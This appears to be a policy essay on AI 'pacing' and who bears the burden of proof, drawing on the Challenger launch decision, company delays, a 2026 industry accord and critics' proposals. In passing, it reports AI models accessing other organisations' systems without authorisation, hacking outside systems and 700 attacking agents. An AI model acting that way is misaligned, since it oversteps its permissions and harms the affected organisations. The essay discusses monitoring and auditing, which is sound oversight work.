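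Anthropic also postponed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, from November to January. This delay works differently, because the company will extend it if its security and safety don't satisfy it by January. The default is to wait until the company shows that it is ready, although it shows this only to itself. The Straits Times reports that the company used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

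Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a six-week delay is "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, a delay of that length would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The table shows what Lifland expects from waiting periods applied to every new model, and what Gould and Bostock expect.

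| Wait after each new model | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later (60-day wait) |

Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Lifland also warns that his figures are medians of very wide ranges. The delays are short because a company can keep using its previous model, which is only slightly worse. The six-week delay seems to slow progress the least, which is a little odd because it does more to shift the burden onto the company.

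### Drift

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals in one of its booster rockets had failed in the cold. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. NASA managers challenged the evidence. Thiokol's managers asked for time to talk privately, then overruled their engineers and approved the launch.

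A contractor normally had to show NASA that its equipment was ready to fly. Witnesses told the Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger disaster, that this burden was reversed at a meeting the night before the launch. Roger Boisjoly, one of the contractor's engineers, testified that "it was up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that a launch would be unsafe, which the engineers couldn't do in one evening.

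Better evidence was available, but people at the meeting had compared only the flights with damaged seals, one of which had launched in warm weather. When the commission included the flights without seal damage, it found damage on all four flights with seals at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the twenty warmer ones.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers hadn't knowingly broken the rules to take a gamble. Seal damage had worried engineers at first, but each safe return made it seem more acceptable, a process she called the "normalization of deviance". NASA also expected engineers to support any recommendation with numbers. This is a good habit when the recommendation is to fly, but when the engineers recommended waiting, it put the burden of proof on the people who were worried.

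The shift wasn't justified, because waiting for a warmer day would have done far less harm than losing the shuttle and its crew. Even doubtful evidence should have been enough to stop the launch. Nobody had openly proposed reversing the rule, and everyone who asked for better data could believe they were just being rigorous.

Something similar could happen in AI. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta has also disclosed a testing incident. These incidents are reasons to ask more of developers. But if each one ends without serious harm, people may get used to them, and an employee who objects to the next may have to show that it is worse than those before.

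*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If they dismissed the warnings because staff couldn't prove that an attack would happen, the case closely resembles *Challenger*.

### Against whom the burden moved in 2026

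*Pacing the Frontier*, which AI company employees signed in July, asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. It didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, or ask companies to show that their models were safe. The burden fell mainly on governments, which would have to build the tools. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added in a personal comment that he would like the companies to start designing these tools without waiting for the U.S. government.

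On 3 September, five state legislators behind the frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and California called on all frontier developers to immediately negotiate a joint pacing framework that third parties could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The companies would keep working together until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" their race for more capable systems. Pacing would continue if nobody could demonstrate this, so the developers would bear the burden of persuasion.

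The letter has no legal force, and some of the coordination it calls for may need government help, since Amodei describes parts of it as legally challenging. The letter also doesn't specify who would decide when safety had overtaken capability, which would be hard to judge because the two aren't measured in the same unit. A company could point to a better method for monitoring its agents, a critic could point to a model that hacks twice as well, and both could be right about the progress they cite.

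The White House took another approach on 29 September, when President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord. Mascellino describes four layers of control: companies should monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all three. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

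Under the accord, a company's engineers have to satisfy its checkers, and the checkers have to satisfy its board. This is a real burden of production, and it may lead boards to ask better questions. But the accord didn't change the default or the burden of persuasion for anybody outside the companies. The public still can't make a company stop by showing that its controls are weak, and a company that ignored its auditor would break a promise but wouldn't break any new rule.

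Anthropic's legislative proposals have changed since then. Its draft bill would have required the government to ask a judge to block a dangerous model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates thought this would make such a model harder to stop, and that the company agreed to revise the bill. In November, Amodei instead described a "well-defined administrative process" for decisions to block a model. An agency could probably act faster than a court, but it would still need a rule for cases in which it was undecided.

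### Too weak, too vague or unnecessary

Some of the harshest critics of pacing are the people who most fear advanced AI. After Amodei's September essay, Häggström compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but revised that figure to 85 after the November essay. Häggström himself wants to stop the car. By his calculation, if only six more generations of models remain before people lose control, waiting 14 days for each would delay that loss by 84 days.

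Häggström also argues that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do. This is hard to dispute if the company is on such a track, but the two sides disagree about whether it is. Someone who believes that rivals would carry on regardless may also expect the delay to be very short.

Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. Meanwhile, he prefers limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research to blocking dangerous models, because he thinks risk assessment is too immature to avoid contested judgement calls about which models to block. A limit on computing power changes the default without anyone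 having to prove a particular model safe or dangerous, though someone would still have to choose and justify the limit.

Amodei's case for pacing instead of stopping depends on his claim that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The complaint seems fair, because an executive who proposes to continue, even slowly, needs evidence that continuing is safe enough. Mowshowitz does agree with Amodei that new rules shouldn't weaken companies' existing liability for harm, and that liability alone isn't enough.

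Leicht (2026) objects in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that pacing remains undefined. People who signed the July statement, for example, had very different speeds in mind. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that going slower would give people "much-needed time", and compared the danger to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Dean Ball, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, said that he and most of the signers he knew wanted a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. If pacing can mean speeding up less than one might have, almost any company can claim to be doing it, and nobody can disprove the claim. Supporters should therefore have to specify a speed, or at least a way to measure it, before they ask opponents to answer them.

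Other critics think there is no need to slow down. On the day of the accord, Trump vowed not to "stifle" AI. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his November proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White) describes other governments' reactions to Amodei's September essay as mixed.

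The accord shows only that six companies were willing to sign a promise, though Trump presented it as proof that the industry can govern itself. Evidence of self-government would be a company delaying a profitable model because an auditor's report found something seriously wrong. Opponents of regulation should want such reports made public, since the reports would support their case better than the signatures do.

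### Tests for a fair shift

A shift in the default is easier to accept if people have named in advance what would cause it. If both sides had listed in June what would change their minds, it would have been harder to claim in August that 700 attacking agents didn't matter because nobody was hurt, or that the attack settled the whole debate. Outsiders should be able to observe the triggers. No list will be complete, and few would have included a message board inside a software store, so an unlisted event as serious as the listed ones should at least start a review.

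The rule should also be symmetrical. If an escape obliges developers to show that their agents are contained, a record such as a year of thorough outside tests without an escape should move the burden back to the critics. A regulator who thinks a wrongful release would be far worse than a wrongful delay can still set a low threshold for moving the burden, but should apply it to reassuring as well as alarming evidence.

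METR's estimate left it unclear whether Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, so a restriction that started and ended at exactly double the old speed might switch on and off with each new estimate. A regulator could instead impose the restriction at twice the old speed and lift it only below 1.5 times, as long as everyone knew both thresholds beforehand.

People should be able to reverse a shift that turns out to be a mistake. A company can abandon a waiting period within a day, while a law that creates an agency may last for decades unless it includes a review date. But some commitments are too easy to reverse. Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because nobody else had a say, and other people can't rely much on a promise that a company may withdraw when it becomes inconvenient. A company could instead promise six months' notice of any change to the trigger for a pause, and no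 change while one of its models is past that trigger.

Finally, somebody other than the party that gains should decide whether the burden has moved. Thiokol's managers failed this test because they wanted to please NASA, a major customer. A company's own safety board has a similar conflict of interest, as would a competitor that would benefit from a freeze or an evaluator that could raise money only by finding danger.

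METR came closer to independence in its investigation of the July attack. It took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. But OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, could redact non-public information from the report, and could have refused the investigators access. Amodei now wants the law to give evaluators this kind of access at every frontier company. If a government also paid the evaluators, their income wouldn't depend on the companies they examined, and the government could pay them the same whether or not they found a danger.
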